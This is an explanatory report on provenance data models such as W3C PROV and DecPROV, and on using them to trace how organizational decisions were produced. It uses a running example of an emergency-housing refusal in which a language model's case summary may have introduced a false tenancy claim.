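# Provenance data models for tracing how organizational decisions were produced

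## What provenance records are and why decisions need them

Provenance is information about the things, steps and people involved in producing something. Museums and archives have long used the word for the documented history of a painting or a set of papers. Computer scientists took up the idea for data in the 1980s, and in 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, issued PROV, a common model for provenance records. Some researchers now want organizations to keep the same kind of records for their decisions.

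Suppose someone applies to a city housing office for emergency housing. A language model summarizes the case file, a caseworker edits the summary into a recommendation to refuse, and a manager approves it. The refusal letter includes a false statement that the applicant already has another tenancy. A provenance record would help the office find out where that statement came from, who could have caught it, and which other decisions it affects.

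The error could have come from several sources, and nobody can tell from the letter which one it was or how many other cases are affected. Another agency's tenancy register may have an out-of-date entry, or someone may have put a stranger's form in the file. The model may have misread a tenancy that ended in March as current, or invented the tenancy. The caseworker may also have made a mistake while editing, which would probably affect only one applicant. If the model tends to misread move-out dates, every file containing one is suspect, and a bad register entry could appear in the work of any office that consults the register.

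### Provenance and data lineage

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), which sets out the PROV data model, defines provenance broadly, as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities that had a part in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data or a thing. The group that did the preparatory work for the standard doubted that a universal definition was possible, and arrived at a working one only after months of discussion. Its report, W3C's *Provenance XG Final Report* (2010), distinguishes provenance from trust and from other metadata (data about data). A file's creation date is provenance because it concerns how the file came about, but its size is only metadata. Trust is a judgment that a reader makes partly on the basis of provenance, and two readers of the same record may judge differently. For the housing letter, the word count of the summary would be only metadata, while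 the version of the model that wrote it would be provenance.

In industry the usual term is data lineage. This report uses "lineage" more narrowly, to mean provenance limited to the datasets and data-processing jobs a dataset came from. Lineage could show that the housing office's case system takes in a copy of the tenancy register every night, but it would not cover the caseworker's edit. The term is used more loosely in the research literature. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses "lineage" both as another name for provenance and for one particular database technique.

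W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an example close to the housing letter. A blogger, Betty, thinks she has spotted an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She retrieves the article's provenance record and works backwards. The chart was made from figures grouped by region, and those came from a government dataset and a list of regions. Derek, who works at a chart company, did both the grouping and the drawing. Betty still doesn't know whether the chart is wrong, but she knows where to look for an error and whom to ask.

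The housing applicant, or an adviser acting for the applicant, needs to trace the decision back from the letter in the same way. Finding the other decisions that the error affected requires tracing forwards, from the faulty item to everything made from it. That is more demanding, because even a careful record of this one refusal doesn't help. The office, and any other office that used the same source, would need connected records for all its decisions.

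### Event logs and statements of reasons

The housing office very likely already has an event log, a list of what happened and when. For this refusal, it might show that the summary was created at 9:15, the recommendation was saved at 9:40 and approved at 11:02, and the letter was sent at 11:03. Analysts who study business processes work from such logs and have standards for them. The engineering body IEEE made the first comprehensive one, XES, an official standard in 2016. Traditional logs tie each event to exactly one case, which is awkward when an event concerns several things. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction. Each event has a type and a timestamp, is treated as instantaneous, and can refer to any number of objects, with a label for the role each one plays. The approval event could then refer to the application,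 the recommendation and the manager.

Such a log may not show whether one step depended on another. The summary came before the recommendation, but the caseworker may not have used it. A caseworker who distrusted the model might have ignored its output and gone back to the file, and the log would look the same. A provenance record can include an explicit assertion that the recommendation was based on the summary.

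Logs and provenance records can overlap. The format of Berti and colleagues also allows labelled relations between two objects, so an office could label one "made from" and record some provenance in its log. But the label would be the office's own, and other organizations' software could not treat it as a derivation unless they agreed on its meaning. Missier (2016), in *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities*, also mentions work on reconstructing provenance from log files.

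A statement of reasons, by contrast, is meant to justify the outcome. The refusal letter probably states that the rule excludes anyone who holds another tenancy, that the applicant holds another tenancy, and that the office therefore refuses. The argument is valid, but the problem is in the second premise. Rereading the letter will not expose it, because an office can state its reasons without stating where it got its facts. Conversely, an office could keep a flawless record of how it produced a refusal and still have applied the wrong rule.

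### From database queries to PROV

The formal study of provenance began with databases. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) dates the first database work to 1990. In databases, the problem is precisely defined as finding which input rows produced a given row in a query's result.

Cheney and colleagues illustrate the answers with a small example, a travel site's database. One table lists agencies with their phone numbers, with BayTours in row *t*₁ and HarborCruz in row *t*₂. Another lists tours, including two boat trips by BayTours (*t*₅ and *t*₆) and one by HarborCruz (*t*₇). A query for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat trip returns both agencies.

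Lineage, in the technical sense, is the set of all input rows that contributed to an output row. For HarborCruz that is {*t*₂, *t*₇}, and for BayTours {*t*₁, *t*₅, *t*₆}. The BayTours set is a little misleading, because either boat trip (*t*₅ or *t*₆) would have been enough. Why-provenance refines lineage by keeping the alternatives apart, as {{*t*₁, *t*₅}, {*t*₁, *t*₆}}. Each inner set is a "witness", a set of input rows sufficient to put the row in the result. How-provenance writes this as algebra, multiplying rows that the query combined and adding alternatives, so BayTours gets *t*₁·*t*₅ + *t*₁·*t*₆. Where-provenance tracks copying, and traces the word "HarborCruz" in the result back to the single cell it came from.

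These distinctions would matter in the housing office. If two separate register entries each showed another tenancy, the refusal would still stand after one was corrected, and a flat list of sources would not show this.

But the database methods depend on a query language in which every operation has a precise meaning. The steps a language model takes to write a summary, or a person takes to edit one, are not defined in this way. Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar, in *A survey on provenance* (2017), arrange the field as a hierarchy in which the less one can assume about a process, the less detail one can collect about it automatically. Database queries are at the top. Further down are processes with unknown internals, for which one can still collect the inputs, outputs and parameters. The model's summarizing step would fit there. At the bottom is whatever metadata people happen to keep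 about an arbitrary process, and the manager's approval may well belong in that class. Even for plain data, the history typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform databases, as Buneman, Khanna and Tan observed in *Data Provenance* (2001).

A separate line of work came from laboratories and their scientific workflow systems, which run a chain of programs in a set order and pass data from each to the next. *Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (Cuevas-Vicenttín, Dey and colleagues, 2012) describes "reproducible science" as one attraction of these systems, with provenance as the means. Moreau and colleagues give two reasons why provenance recording suits them. One central engine calls every step, so developers can build the recording into that engine, and the scientist who will read the record understands the workflow because they designed it. Neither condition holds in the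 housing office. No central engine controls the caseworker's steps, and the people who most need the record, the applicant and whoever hears the appeal, had no part in designing the process. Even in science, according to Missier in 2016, provenance research had largely yet to deliver on reproducibility.

By the mid-2000s there were many such systems, each with its own format. Researchers at a 2006 workshop decided to compare them and started a series of "Provenance Challenges". In the first, every team represented the provenance of the same brain-imaging workflow in its own system and answered a fixed set of queries about it. Sixteen or seventeen teams took part (the organizers' accounts differ). In the second, teams had to exchange records and query the combined set, which led to a shared format, the Open Provenance Model. In the third, in 2009, teams exported records in this format and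 imported one another's. Moreau and colleagues take this as proof that systems could exchange provenance and that the idea was ready for standardization. That seems fair for research computing, but the systems came mostly from that field, and the challenges did not test whether anyone could capture what happens in an office.

*The Open Provenance Model Core Specification (v1.1)* (Moreau, Clifford and colleagues, 2010) covers digital data, physical objects such as cars, and "immaterial entities such as decisions". One of its worked examples is a man baking a cake. It limits provenance to records of what has happened or is under way, not plans for what should happen.

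W3C set up a preparatory group in September 2009. Its members collected 33 use cases, some from e-government and public policy, and wrote three broad scenarios to represent them all. The scenario closest to the housing office case concerns an epidemiologist whose study of a fictitious "owl flu" ends up in briefing papers for civil servants. Most of the scenario is about the data behind the study, and the officials' choice appears only at the end.

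A full working group followed in 2011, and after 152 teleconferences and 8,820 public emails it published PROV on 30 April 2013. According to W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), PROV is meant to let people publish and exchange provenance on the web and between other information systems. It describes things, activities and those responsible for them in general terms, and Moreau and colleagues maintain that it can represent what people do as readily as what software does. Their claim is about what PROV can represent, and getting busy people to supply the information is a separate problem.

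### Accountability as an actor and a forum

The usual argument for extending provenance records to decisions is accountability, a word with many uses. In 2007 the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He deliberately defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

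The actor can be an official or a whole organization. The forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist, and the actor need not take orders from it. For the refused application, the housing office and the manager who signed are both actors. An appeal court and the city's ombudsman are both possible forums, with different powers. Many ombudsmen cannot impose a penalty, which is why Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than sanctions. Consequences include bad publicity and a report that leads somebody else to act.

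Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens also insists that transparency is not accountability, because information can be open to everyone without any particular forum examining it. By that standard, a housing office that published the provenance of every refusal but answered to nobody about them would be transparent but not accountable.

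Provenance is most useful when the actor informs the forum and the forum asks questions. If an ombudsman has only the letter and asks why the office refused, the office will cite the rule about other tenancies. A provenance record lets the ombudsman ask more specific questions. If the tenancy first appears in the model's summary and is in no document in the file, the ombudsman can ask the caseworker why it was left in during editing, and ask the manager whether the file was on the screen at the time of approval. The ombudsman then judges whether the answers are good enough, using standards that come from law and professional practice, not from the record.

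The forum also has to find the right actor, which is harder when several organizations contribute to the decision. The tenancy register may belong to another agency and the language model to a supplier. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out in *Decision Provenance* that once data crosses a technical or organizational boundary, people usually can't see where it goes or what happens to it. It is then hard to work out what went wrong, who is responsible, or even which organizations were involved. In their account, people and organizations answer for decisions and for the machines they control, so the housing office could not discharge its duty by blaming the model. They propose extending provenance to a decision's inputs and later effects. They add that technology alone will not solve accountability, and they found that earlier researchers had given little thought to provenance for this purpose.

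The evidence on whether such records work includes many data models and prototypes but few studies of organizations that keep provenance for their decisions. In 2016, Missier knew of no published case study of capturing provenance from processes involving people, and Herschel and colleagues noted a year later that practical applications had not widely adopted provenance research of any kind. A specification is good evidence of what a record can express, and a prototype can show that capture works in the setting its builders chose. But only a study of busy caseworkers at work could establish how they would treat either.

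## The W3C PROV data model

A PROV record is a graph. Its nodes are entities, activities and PROV agents, and its edges are relations between them, such as "was derived from". Seven core relations cover most of a simple record, and an extended set adds versions, plans, roles and records about other records. A companion specification defines which conclusions software may draw from a graph and which graphs it should reject.

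### Entities, activities and PROV agents

W3C defines an entity as a physical, digital, conceptual or other kind of thing, real or imaginary, "with some fixed aspects". When one of those aspects changes, the result is a new entity. In W3C's example, someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge. The drive used one entity, the car in Boston, and generated another, the car in Cambridge. Likewise, if the caseworker saves the recommendation at 9:40 and changes a sentence at 10:15, the two versions are separate entities. A record that gives both the same identifier can't show which version the manager approved.

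An activity happens over a period of time and does something to or with entities. Summarizing the case file, editing the summary and approving the recommendation are all activities. Nothing can be both an entity and an activity.

A PROV agent bears "some form of responsibility" for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for what another PROV agent did. W3C names three types (person, organization and software agent, meaning running software) and acknowledges that there are others. The caseworker, the manager, the housing office and the language model can all be PROV agents. W3C uses "responsibility" very broadly, and one of its examples is a grammar checker. Listing the model as a PROV agent therefore doesn't make it an actor in Bovens's sense, one that must explain itself to a forum.

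A PROV agent can also be an entity, so a record can include the agent's own history. For the grammar checker, W3C suggests recording the vendor and version history. The housing office could record its language model's version in the same way.

### The seven core relations

W3C writes its examples in PROV-N, a notation meant for human readers and defined by Moreau and Missier (2013). Each statement is the name of a relation followed by its arguments. The names are in the past tense because PROV, like the Open Provenance Model before it, doesn't cover the future. The arguments follow English word order, so `wasDerivedFrom(recommendation, summary)` means that the recommendation was derived from the summary.

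| Relation | In PROV-N | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | `wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarizing, -)` | Summarizing finished producing the summary |
| Usage | `used(summarizing, caseFile, -)` | Summarizing began to use the case file |
| Communication | `wasInformedBy(editing, summarizing)` | Editing used some unnamed entity that summarizing had generated |
| Derivation | `wasDerivedFrom(recommendation, summary)` | Someone or something made the recommendation from the summary |
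| Attribution | `wasAttributedTo(recommendation, caseworker)` | The caseworker bears some responsibility for the recommendation's existence |
| Association | `wasAssociatedWith(editing, caseworker, -)` | The caseworker had a role in the editing |
| Delegation | `actedOnBehalfOf(caseworker, housingOffice)` | The caseworker acted for the office, which keeps some responsibility |

The dash stands for a missing time in the first two rows and a missing plan in the association row. The grammar requires the dash, although several W3C examples leave it out.

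Generation is the moment when an activity finishes producing an entity, and usage is the moment when an activity starts to use one. The entity could not have affected the activity before then. The statement `used(approving, recommendation, 2026-05-12T10:58:00)` therefore records when the manager opened the recommendation but not how long they spent reading it. An activity can have a start time and an end time, so the length of the approval is the closest available clue to the reading time.

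Communication and attribution are useful when some details of how something was produced are unknown. W3C's example of communication is a celebrity article whose writing "was informed by" the interception of voicemails. The statement links the two activities without identifying a specific recording or transcript. Attribution links a document to its author without describing the activity that produced it, so it suits cases where the office knows who wrote a document but not how.

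Outside the core, PROV has relations for the start and end of an activity and for the invalidation of an entity. An entity can trigger a start or an end. In one W3C example, an approval document ends an editing activity. Invalidation covers both destruction and expiry, such as when a two-for-one beer offer lapses at the end of happy hour. The housing office could treat an entry in the tenancy register as an entity that expires when the tenancy ends.

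### Derivation, revision, quotation and primary source

The ombudsman mostly needs derivations to trace the false tenancy back from the letter. W3C defines a derivation as the transformation of one entity into another, the update of an entity to produce a new one, or the construction of a new entity from an existing one. In each case, the older entity must have affected the newer one.

In PROV, usage followed by generation is necessary for a derivation but not sufficient. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas, and W3C would not normally call the painting a derivation from that paint. PROV includes no test for what else is required, and W3C treats derivation as determined "by unspecified means", so a person or program has to decide. If the caseworker opened the summary and then ignored it, the editing used the summary but the recommendation doesn't derive from it, and possibly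 only the caseworker knows that.

PROV has three subtypes of derivation. In a revision, the new entity contains substantial content from the original, though W3C doesn't say how much is substantial. A quotation repeats all or part of an entity, and the person quoting may or may not be the original author. A primary source comes from someone with direct knowledge of the topic at the time, without hindsight. PROV-N writes all three as a derivation with a label:

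`wasDerivedFrom(letter, recommendation, [prov:type='prov:Quotation'])`

If the refusal letter copies its sentence about the tenancy from the recommendation, "quotation" is the most informative label. W3C's example of a primary source is the journal of a pharmacist in Napoleon's army, which Charles Minard probably used for his 1869 map of the 1812 Russian campaign. The same document can be a primary source for one thing and not for another, and W3C leaves that judgment to the conventions of each field. A signed tenancy agreement could be a primary source for the register entry, but it is more debatable whether the register is a primary source for the model's summary.

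*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) allows software to infer, when one entity is recorded as a revision of another, that the two present aspects of the same thing. A summary of the evidence and a recommendation to refuse are arguably two different things, even though the recommendation may keep most of the summary's wording. Plain derivation is safer there, and revision suits a second draft of the same recommendation.

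The constraints document has no special rules for quotations or primary sources, so a validator will accept a quotation that shares no words with its source.

### Roles, times and plans

The core relations connect two things each, but offices often need to record more, such as when the manager opened the recommendation and in what capacity. PROV-N has optional places for this:

`wasAssociatedWith(approving, manager, allocationPolicy, [prov:role="approver"])`

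Attaching a time or a role to a relation is harder in RDF, W3C's data format for the web, because a basic RDF statement only links two things. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013), which expresses PROV as a vocabulary for RDF data, handles this by adding a node for the relation itself. Besides linking the approval to the recommendation, the record can include a "usage" node that points to the recommendation and holds the time. An "association" node can hold a role and a plan. In the paper's example, Derek, who draws the newspaper's chart, has the role of "illustrationist", and his plan is a tutorial he followed. *PROV-O* calls these relations "qualified" and recommends the shorter form when there is nothing to add.

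PROV has no standard list of roles. If one office writes "approver" and another writes "authorizing officer", software cannot match the two terms unless the offices agree that they mean the same thing.

A plan is an entity that represents the steps one or more PROV agents intended to take towards a goal. The manager's plan could be the city's allocation policy. Because plans are entities, they can have versions and a history of their own, so a record could show that the manager worked from last year's policy. W3C suggests comparing a plan with the recorded steps to check whether people carried it out, but according to Cheney and colleagues, a validator applying PROV's own rules checks only that the plan is an entity. They also point out that a missing plan could mean either that there was no plan or that nobody identified it.

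### Versions, files and bundles

People refer to documents both in general and in particular. In one of W3C's examples, Alice cites a dated version of her article because she may edit it later, while Bob cites the article whatever its current text. PROV connects the two with specialization:

`specializationOf(recommendationV2, recommendation)`

In PROV, an entity that is a specialization of another shares every aspect of the more general entity and adds some of its own. Two versions of a recommendation are both specializations of the general recommendation. They are also alternates of each other, which means that they present aspects of the same thing. The alternate relation doesn't show which version came first or whether either affected the other.

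A specialization inherits the attributes of the more general entity. If the office labels the general recommendation "draft", software may attach that label to every version, including the one the manager approved. The office should attach labels that can change to the individual versions.

A case file can be modeled as a PROV collection, which is an entity whose members are also entities. The statement `hadMember(caseFile, medicalReport)` records that a medical report is in the file. Such statements need not cover every member, and W3C describes a collection with three known members as one that "may have other members". The lack of a statement about a stranger's form therefore doesn't prove that the form was absent from the applicant's file.

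A bundle is a named set of PROV statements. It is also an entity, so a record can state who made the bundle, when, and from what. W3C calls this provenance of provenance. W3C's main example uses two bundles to give two accounts of a single W3C draft. The authors' account, attributed to one of them, covers who edited and contributed. The process account, attributed to the consortium, covers publication requests and the policy behind them. Auditors could use this kind of record to check due process.

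In the housing case, the case-management system might produce one bundle automatically while the caseworker writes another from memory. An appeal panel could then see whether the claim that the manager read the file came from the system or the caseworker. A program can also merge two bundles into a third and record that it derives from both. Bundles cannot contain other bundles. In PROV-O, adding or removing a single statement makes a different bundle, so a corrected record is a new entity that the office can link to the old one.

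### What software may infer

Cheney and colleagues list inferences that software may, but need not, use to add statements to a record. Most of these inferences cannot be reversed, and the list omits several plausible ones.

| If the record has | Software may infer | It may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| A derivation that names its activity | That activity used the older entity and generated the newer one | |
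| A derivation with no named activity | The older entity influenced the newer one | That a single activity used one and generated the other |
| An activity that used one entity and generated another | The first entity influenced the activity, which influenced the second | That the second derives from the first |
| A letter derived from a recommendation, and the recommendation from a summary | No direct relation between letter and summary | That the letter derives from the summary |
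| An entity that one activity generated and another used | Communication between the activities | |
| Communication between two activities | Some entity passed between them | Which entity it was |
| Attribution of an entity to a PROV agent | The PROV agent was associated with some activity that generated it | Which activity it was |
| Delegation | Both PROV agents were associated with some activity | How they shared responsibility |

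A derivation implies a usage and a generation only if it names the activity, because otherwise there might have been one activity or several. Lebo and colleagues describe a case where omitting the activity is reasonable. Derek corrects a typing error in a blog post and records that the second version revises the first, but does not record the editing.

The reverse inference does not hold, as the unused paint example shows. Derivation is also not transitive. Suppose the model's summary takes the tenancy from the register, and the recommendation takes only the household size from the summary. Both derivations are true, but nothing from the register reached the recommendation. Software can still follow the chain backwards and list everything on it, but the listed items are only possible sources of the error.

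Communication isn't transitive either. Suppose a record treats the handling of an application as one long activity. At the start, the handling produces a note that the finance team uses in its review, and near the end it uses the report from a medical assessment. The review was informed by the handling, and the handling was informed by the assessment, but the assessment couldn't have informed the review because the review finished before the assessment began. Splitting the handling into shorter activities would remove the false impression that the two were linked.

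The remaining inferences are less surprising. A declared entity must have a generation and an invalidation, even if nobody knows when, and a declared activity must have a start and an end. A trigger that starts or ends an activity must itself have been generated. Specialization is transitive, and an entity that specializes another is also its alternate. Every entity is an alternate of itself, and the alternate relation is symmetric and transitive. All seven core relations, along with start, end and invalidation, count as forms of influence.

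### How a validator rejects a record

PROV-N's grammar determines whether each statement is well formed. A set of statements is valid if together they describe a consistent history. W3C recommends that applications check validity but does not require it. A consistent record of the housing refusal would be valid even though the tenancy information is false.

Some of the rules concern the order of events. An entity cannot be used before it is generated, and an activity can use an entity only between the activity's start and end. A derived entity must be strictly newer than its source. Uniqueness rules require statements about the same event to agree. If one statement gives 9:15 as the time the summarizing activity generated the summary and another gives 9:20, the validator cannot merge them and rejects the record.

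Other rules forbid particular patterns. For example, nothing may be a specialization of itself, an empty collection may not have members, and a derivation may not identify a particular usage or generation while leaving its activity blank. Moreau and Missier's examples of correct PROV-N grammar include `wasDerivedFrom(e2, e1, -, g2, u1)`, which breaks the last of these rules, so a grammatical statement can still make a record invalid.

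Here is a small invalid record:

```
entity(summary)
entity(recommendation)
wasDerivedFrom(recommendation, summary)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, recommendation)
```

An office could produce this by accident if the caseworker writes the recommendation from the summary, then pastes a corrected sentence back into the summary, and the system keeps the same identifier for the summary after the change.

The validator first adds whatever the inferences allow. Both entities are declared, so each gets a generation event, *g*₁ for the summary and *g*₂ for the recommendation. It then draws arrows to show the order of events. The first derivation requires *g*₁ to come strictly before *g*₂, and the second requires the reverse. The arrows form a loop that no history could satisfy, so the validator rejects the record. Giving the corrected summary its own identifier solves the problem, because the recommendation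 then falls between the two versions of the summary. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides describe an online service, ProvValidator, that checks records against these rules.

The same loop passes if the first two lines are missing. Only declared entities get a generation event automatically, and without those events there is nothing to put in order, so an office that wants loops caught needs to declare its entities. Cheney and colleagues limited the inference on purpose. If every entity mentioned had to have a generating activity, and every such activity a trigger, software could keep adding earlier entities and activities forever. With the limit, the procedure always finishes in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the records.

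The ordering check does not use clock times, because different systems' clocks may disagree. Suppose the register entry expired on 31 March and the model used it on 12 May. The record is still valid, even though PROV requires use to come before invalidation and the dates show the opposite order. An application may flag the dates as suspicious but does not have to. This warning could be the housing office's most valuable check, since an out-of-date entry may have caused the error.

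A validator also checks each bundle separately. If the first derivation in the loop were in the caseworker's bundle and the second in the system's, both bundles could pass. Someone would have to merge the bundles to find the contradiction.

### The PROV documents and their status in 2026

The PROV family has twelve documents. Four are Recommendations, W3C's term for its finished standards: PROV-DM for the model, PROV-O for the RDF vocabulary, PROV-N for the notation and PROV-CONSTRAINTS for the rules. The other eight, including an overview and a primer, are notes rather than Recommendations. PROV-XML defines an XML format, PROV-AQ covers how to find and query provenance on the web, and PROV-LINKS connects statements across bundles. PROV-DICTIONARY adds collections in which each member has a key. PROV-DC maps PROV to Dublin Core, a common vocabulary for describing documents. PROV-SEM (Cheney,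 2013) restates the model in first-order logic. Open Provenance also hosts a draft of PROV-JSON, a format convenient for web applications.

The group behind these documents closed on 19 June 2013, according to the archived page of W3C's *Provenance Working Group*. W3C had expected to publish a new edition after finishing RDF 1.1, which it completed in 2014, but in August 2026 its PROV-DM page still carried the April 2013 text. The lack of a new edition matters little, because the 2013 text specified that its references to RDF data types would automatically switch to the new version of RDF.

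People still report mistakes in PROV. On one day in April 2026, John Walker sent four possible errata to W3C's public comments list, and Luc Moreau, one of PROV-DM's editors, replied in May. Walker then reported an ambiguity in PROV-N's grammar and, in July, another erratum. Judging by their titles, these reports concern notation, examples and attributes, and don't affect the rules of inference. PROV-N does contain such errors, including an example with a document's identifier where the grammar requires a time, and two spellings of the label for primary sources.

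W3C also hosts a community group on cryptographic provenance for AI-assisted scientific and technical work (W3C, 2026). Hans-Martin Will proposed the group in August, and it plans to write a new specification and conformance tests rather than revise PROV.

### What PROV does not express

PROV has no measure of how much one thing influenced another. In W3C's example of delegation, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, and W3C explicitly leaves open who bears responsibility "and to what degree". Likewise, a recommendation that copies nine tenths of a summary can have the same derivation in PROV as one that borrows a single date from it.

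A standard PROV record cannot establish that something caused the outcome of a decision. A derivation requires some influence, but the model cannot express, for example, that an office would have granted an application if a sentence about the tenancy had been missing. Unlike how-provenance in databases, PROV's derivations also don't show whether one of two sources would have been enough on its own.

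PROV also has no standard relation that connects a refusal to the argument for it, though a plan can identify the policy that the manager relied on. An office can add its own attribute, such as `office:reason="holds another tenancy"`. Other software can store and pass on the text, but W3C does not define what such attributes mean.

Things that did not happen are even harder to represent in PROV, which has no negative form of `used`. The ombudsman may most want to know that the manager never opened the case file, but a missing `used` statement could mean either that the manager didn't open it or that nobody recorded it. PROV also has no specific relation for options that the office considered and rejected.

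Some of these gaps follow from W3C's aim of a model that any field could use. W3C expected each field to add its own types, roles and attributes without changing the standard meanings. PROV-N also allows new relations, as long as their names carry a prefix showing where they come from. Any compliant program must be able to read statements that use these relations, but may ignore them.

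## Extending PROV from data to decisions

Researchers have extended provenance to decisions in at least three ways. A group at the University of Southampton modeled the choices of simulated ambulances so that someone could later ask why no ambulance had rescued a particular casualty. Nicholas Car of Geoscience Australia created DecPROV, a vocabulary for describing what happens within a single decision. Singh and colleagues use "decision provenance" more broadly to mean the flow of data through chains of systems and organizations before and after a decision, which they say is distinct from DecPROV.

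### Why no ambulance came

*Provenance of Decisions in Emergency Response Environments* (Naja, Moreau and Rogers, 2010) uses RoboCup Rescue, a competition in which programs run the emergency services of a simulated city after an earthquake. Collapsed buildings trap civilians and block roads. The ambulances start with only a map and learn the rest by driving around and exchanging messages. In this study, each ambulance sorted the civilians it knew about by distance, drove to the nearest, dug that person out and took them to a refuge, regardless of how badly hurt the others were.

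The researchers began with the questions they wanted to answer and worked out from those what the software had to record. They chose four:

1. What steps did an ambulance take to rescue civilian C1?
2. Why did nobody rescue C2, who died?
3. Why did an ambulance with C2 at the top of its list rescue C3 next?
4. What caused the long delay in saving C4?

They then split the software into parts that made different decisions, such as sorting the list, planning a route and choosing the next action. They represented the messages between these parts in the Open Provenance Model, PROV's predecessor. In the resulting graph, a decision to unload a civilian depends on two recorded facts, that the ambulance is carrying someone and that it is at a refuge.

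Three of the questions start from something that happened, so a program can follow the graph from there. The question about C2 can't be answered that way, because an ambulance that never set out for C2 leaves no rescue to trace. Naja and colleagues instead borrow a database technique for explaining why a query did not return a particular item. They check each ambulance's successive sorted lists to see which ones omit C2. If C2 was never on the list, the ambulance probably had no information about C2. If C2 was on it but always below someone else, distance explains the outcome.

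The method works because each list holds every civilian the ambulance is aware of, and the ambulance picks its targets only from that list. A missing name therefore shows that the ambulance was unaware of that civilian and could not have picked them. A caseworker keeps no such list of possible outcomes. Nunes and colleagues, who study choices such as whether to book a cheap hotel or share an expensive one with a colleague, assume that nobody records the human reasoning at the time.

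Naja and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They briefly explain how to answer each question but report no measurements of how reliable the answers are. The graph also doesn't show whether distance was the right rule. If C2 died because three people with sprained ankles were closer, the graph would show that the ambulance worked as its programmers intended.

### DecPROV's questions, options and answers

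Car (2017) argues in *Modelling causes for actions with the Decision and PROV ontologies* that PROV can represent what information a process used and who did what and when, but not why. Although a reader can sometimes infer a motive from the instructions a person was following, as Car concedes, PROV has no dedicated terms for motives. Car took such terms from the *Decision Ontology*, an older vocabulary by Piotr Nowara that a W3C preparatory group published in 2012 and that never became a standard. It is meant for answering questions such as which options people are considering and what choosing each one involves. It can describe both how someone should make a decision and how someone made it. Car used it only to describe decisions already made, because PROV covers the past.

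DecPROV has five main terms, each of which is a special kind of PROV entity or activity.

| DecPROV term | Kind of thing in PROV | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Entity | Should the office offer this applicant emergency housing? |
| Decision making | Activity | Everything the staff do to settle the question |
| Option selection | Activity | Considering a refusal, or considering an offer |
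| Requirement | Plan | To refuse, the applicant must hold another tenancy |
| Answer | Entity | Refuse |

Car's main example is a doctor choosing an antibiotic for a throat infection. The patient fails a requirement for penicillin because of an allergy to it, but meets the requirements for amoxicillin, so the doctor chooses amoxicillin. This is medically alarming because amoxicillin is itself a penicillin. Car calls the outcome "legal" only in the sense that amoxicillin is a therapy, which is the type of answer the question required. A DecPROV record can show which requirements a decision relied on, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether they were sound.

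DecPROV would still help with the housing refusal. The false tenancy would appear in the record as the fact that satisfied a requirement, and an adviser could trace the answer back to the requirement, the fact, and the fact's source. Without terms like DecPROV's, reasons tend to end up in free text. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook used by humans* (2026) describes software for scientists in which someone has to mark one of several curve fits as accepted. An audit of seven months of use found the reason for that choice only in the unstructured text of one study. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) makes Car's complaint about automated research, where ordinary provenance can show that one task used another's output but not why the workflow took that path.

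### Options that nobody chose

Car also argues that PROV cannot represent an outcome that a decision-maker did not select. Every PROV relation between an activity and an entity records some influence, and an unselected outcome had none. Car finds it hard to imagine how a relation such as "could have generated" would fit. Adding the unselected outcome to the graph makes matters worse, because W3C's *PROV Constraints* allows software to infer that something generated it, even if it is an offer letter that the housing office never wrote.

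DecPROV's workaround is to record that somebody considered the option. Each option gets its own activity, and only the successful one generates an answer:

```
activity(considerRefusal, [prov:type='decprov:OptionSelection'])
activity(considerOffer, [prov:type='decprov:OptionSelection'])
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, considerRefusal, -)
```

Car applies this to a household example in which Nick took out the rubbish. Nick must have made a choice before acting, so Car adds two option selections, one for the rubbish and one for "modelling", rather than recording only that the question "What should Nick do?" started the activity. The rubbish selection generates a plan to take out the rubbish, and the "modelling" selection generates nothing.

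The workaround's success depends on how a reader should interpret the missing result. In ordinary PROV, a missing statement may only mean that nobody recorded it. Car's paper deals with this through a rule that only one option selection per question can produce a result, so once the record contains the refusal, considering the offer cannot also have produced an answer. However, Car's *Decision Provenance ontology (DecPROV)*, the documentation for version 1.1, requires that "at least one" option selection yield an outcome. Under that wording, the missing result for the offer is ambiguous again.

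DecPROV also requires at least two option selections for every question, which causes more trouble in an office. A caseworker who sees the tenancy and never thinks about an offer has made only one selection. The office must then either break the rule or enter an option that nobody considered, which an appeal panel could take as proof that the caseworker weighed alternatives.

The workaround also gives the rejected outcome no node of its own. If the caseworker considered three weeks in a hostel, the hostel's name and the cost can only go in the description of the activity. Car is right that PROV cannot treat an offer nobody made as a result, but plain PROV arguably has a better solution than the workaround. Entities can be imaginary, so the office could declare a *proposal* for a hostel place, which somebody did think up and the decision did use. PROV has no standard way to mark the proposal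 as rejected, but the office could add an attribute for that.

*Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) uses PROV activities for planned actions that nobody has performed yet, although PROV is meant to describe the past. This suits a closed system whose users all know the convention, but software that applies W3C's inference rules would treat each planned action as having started and ended.

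Car concludes that it is hard to describe the options a decision-maker rejected. The paper's best suggestion is to record the requirements and the facts, so that a reader can work out which options were open. This is reasonable for a rule about allergies or tenancies, but it helps much less when a manager has discretion to weigh, say, an applicant's poor health against a shortage of rooms.

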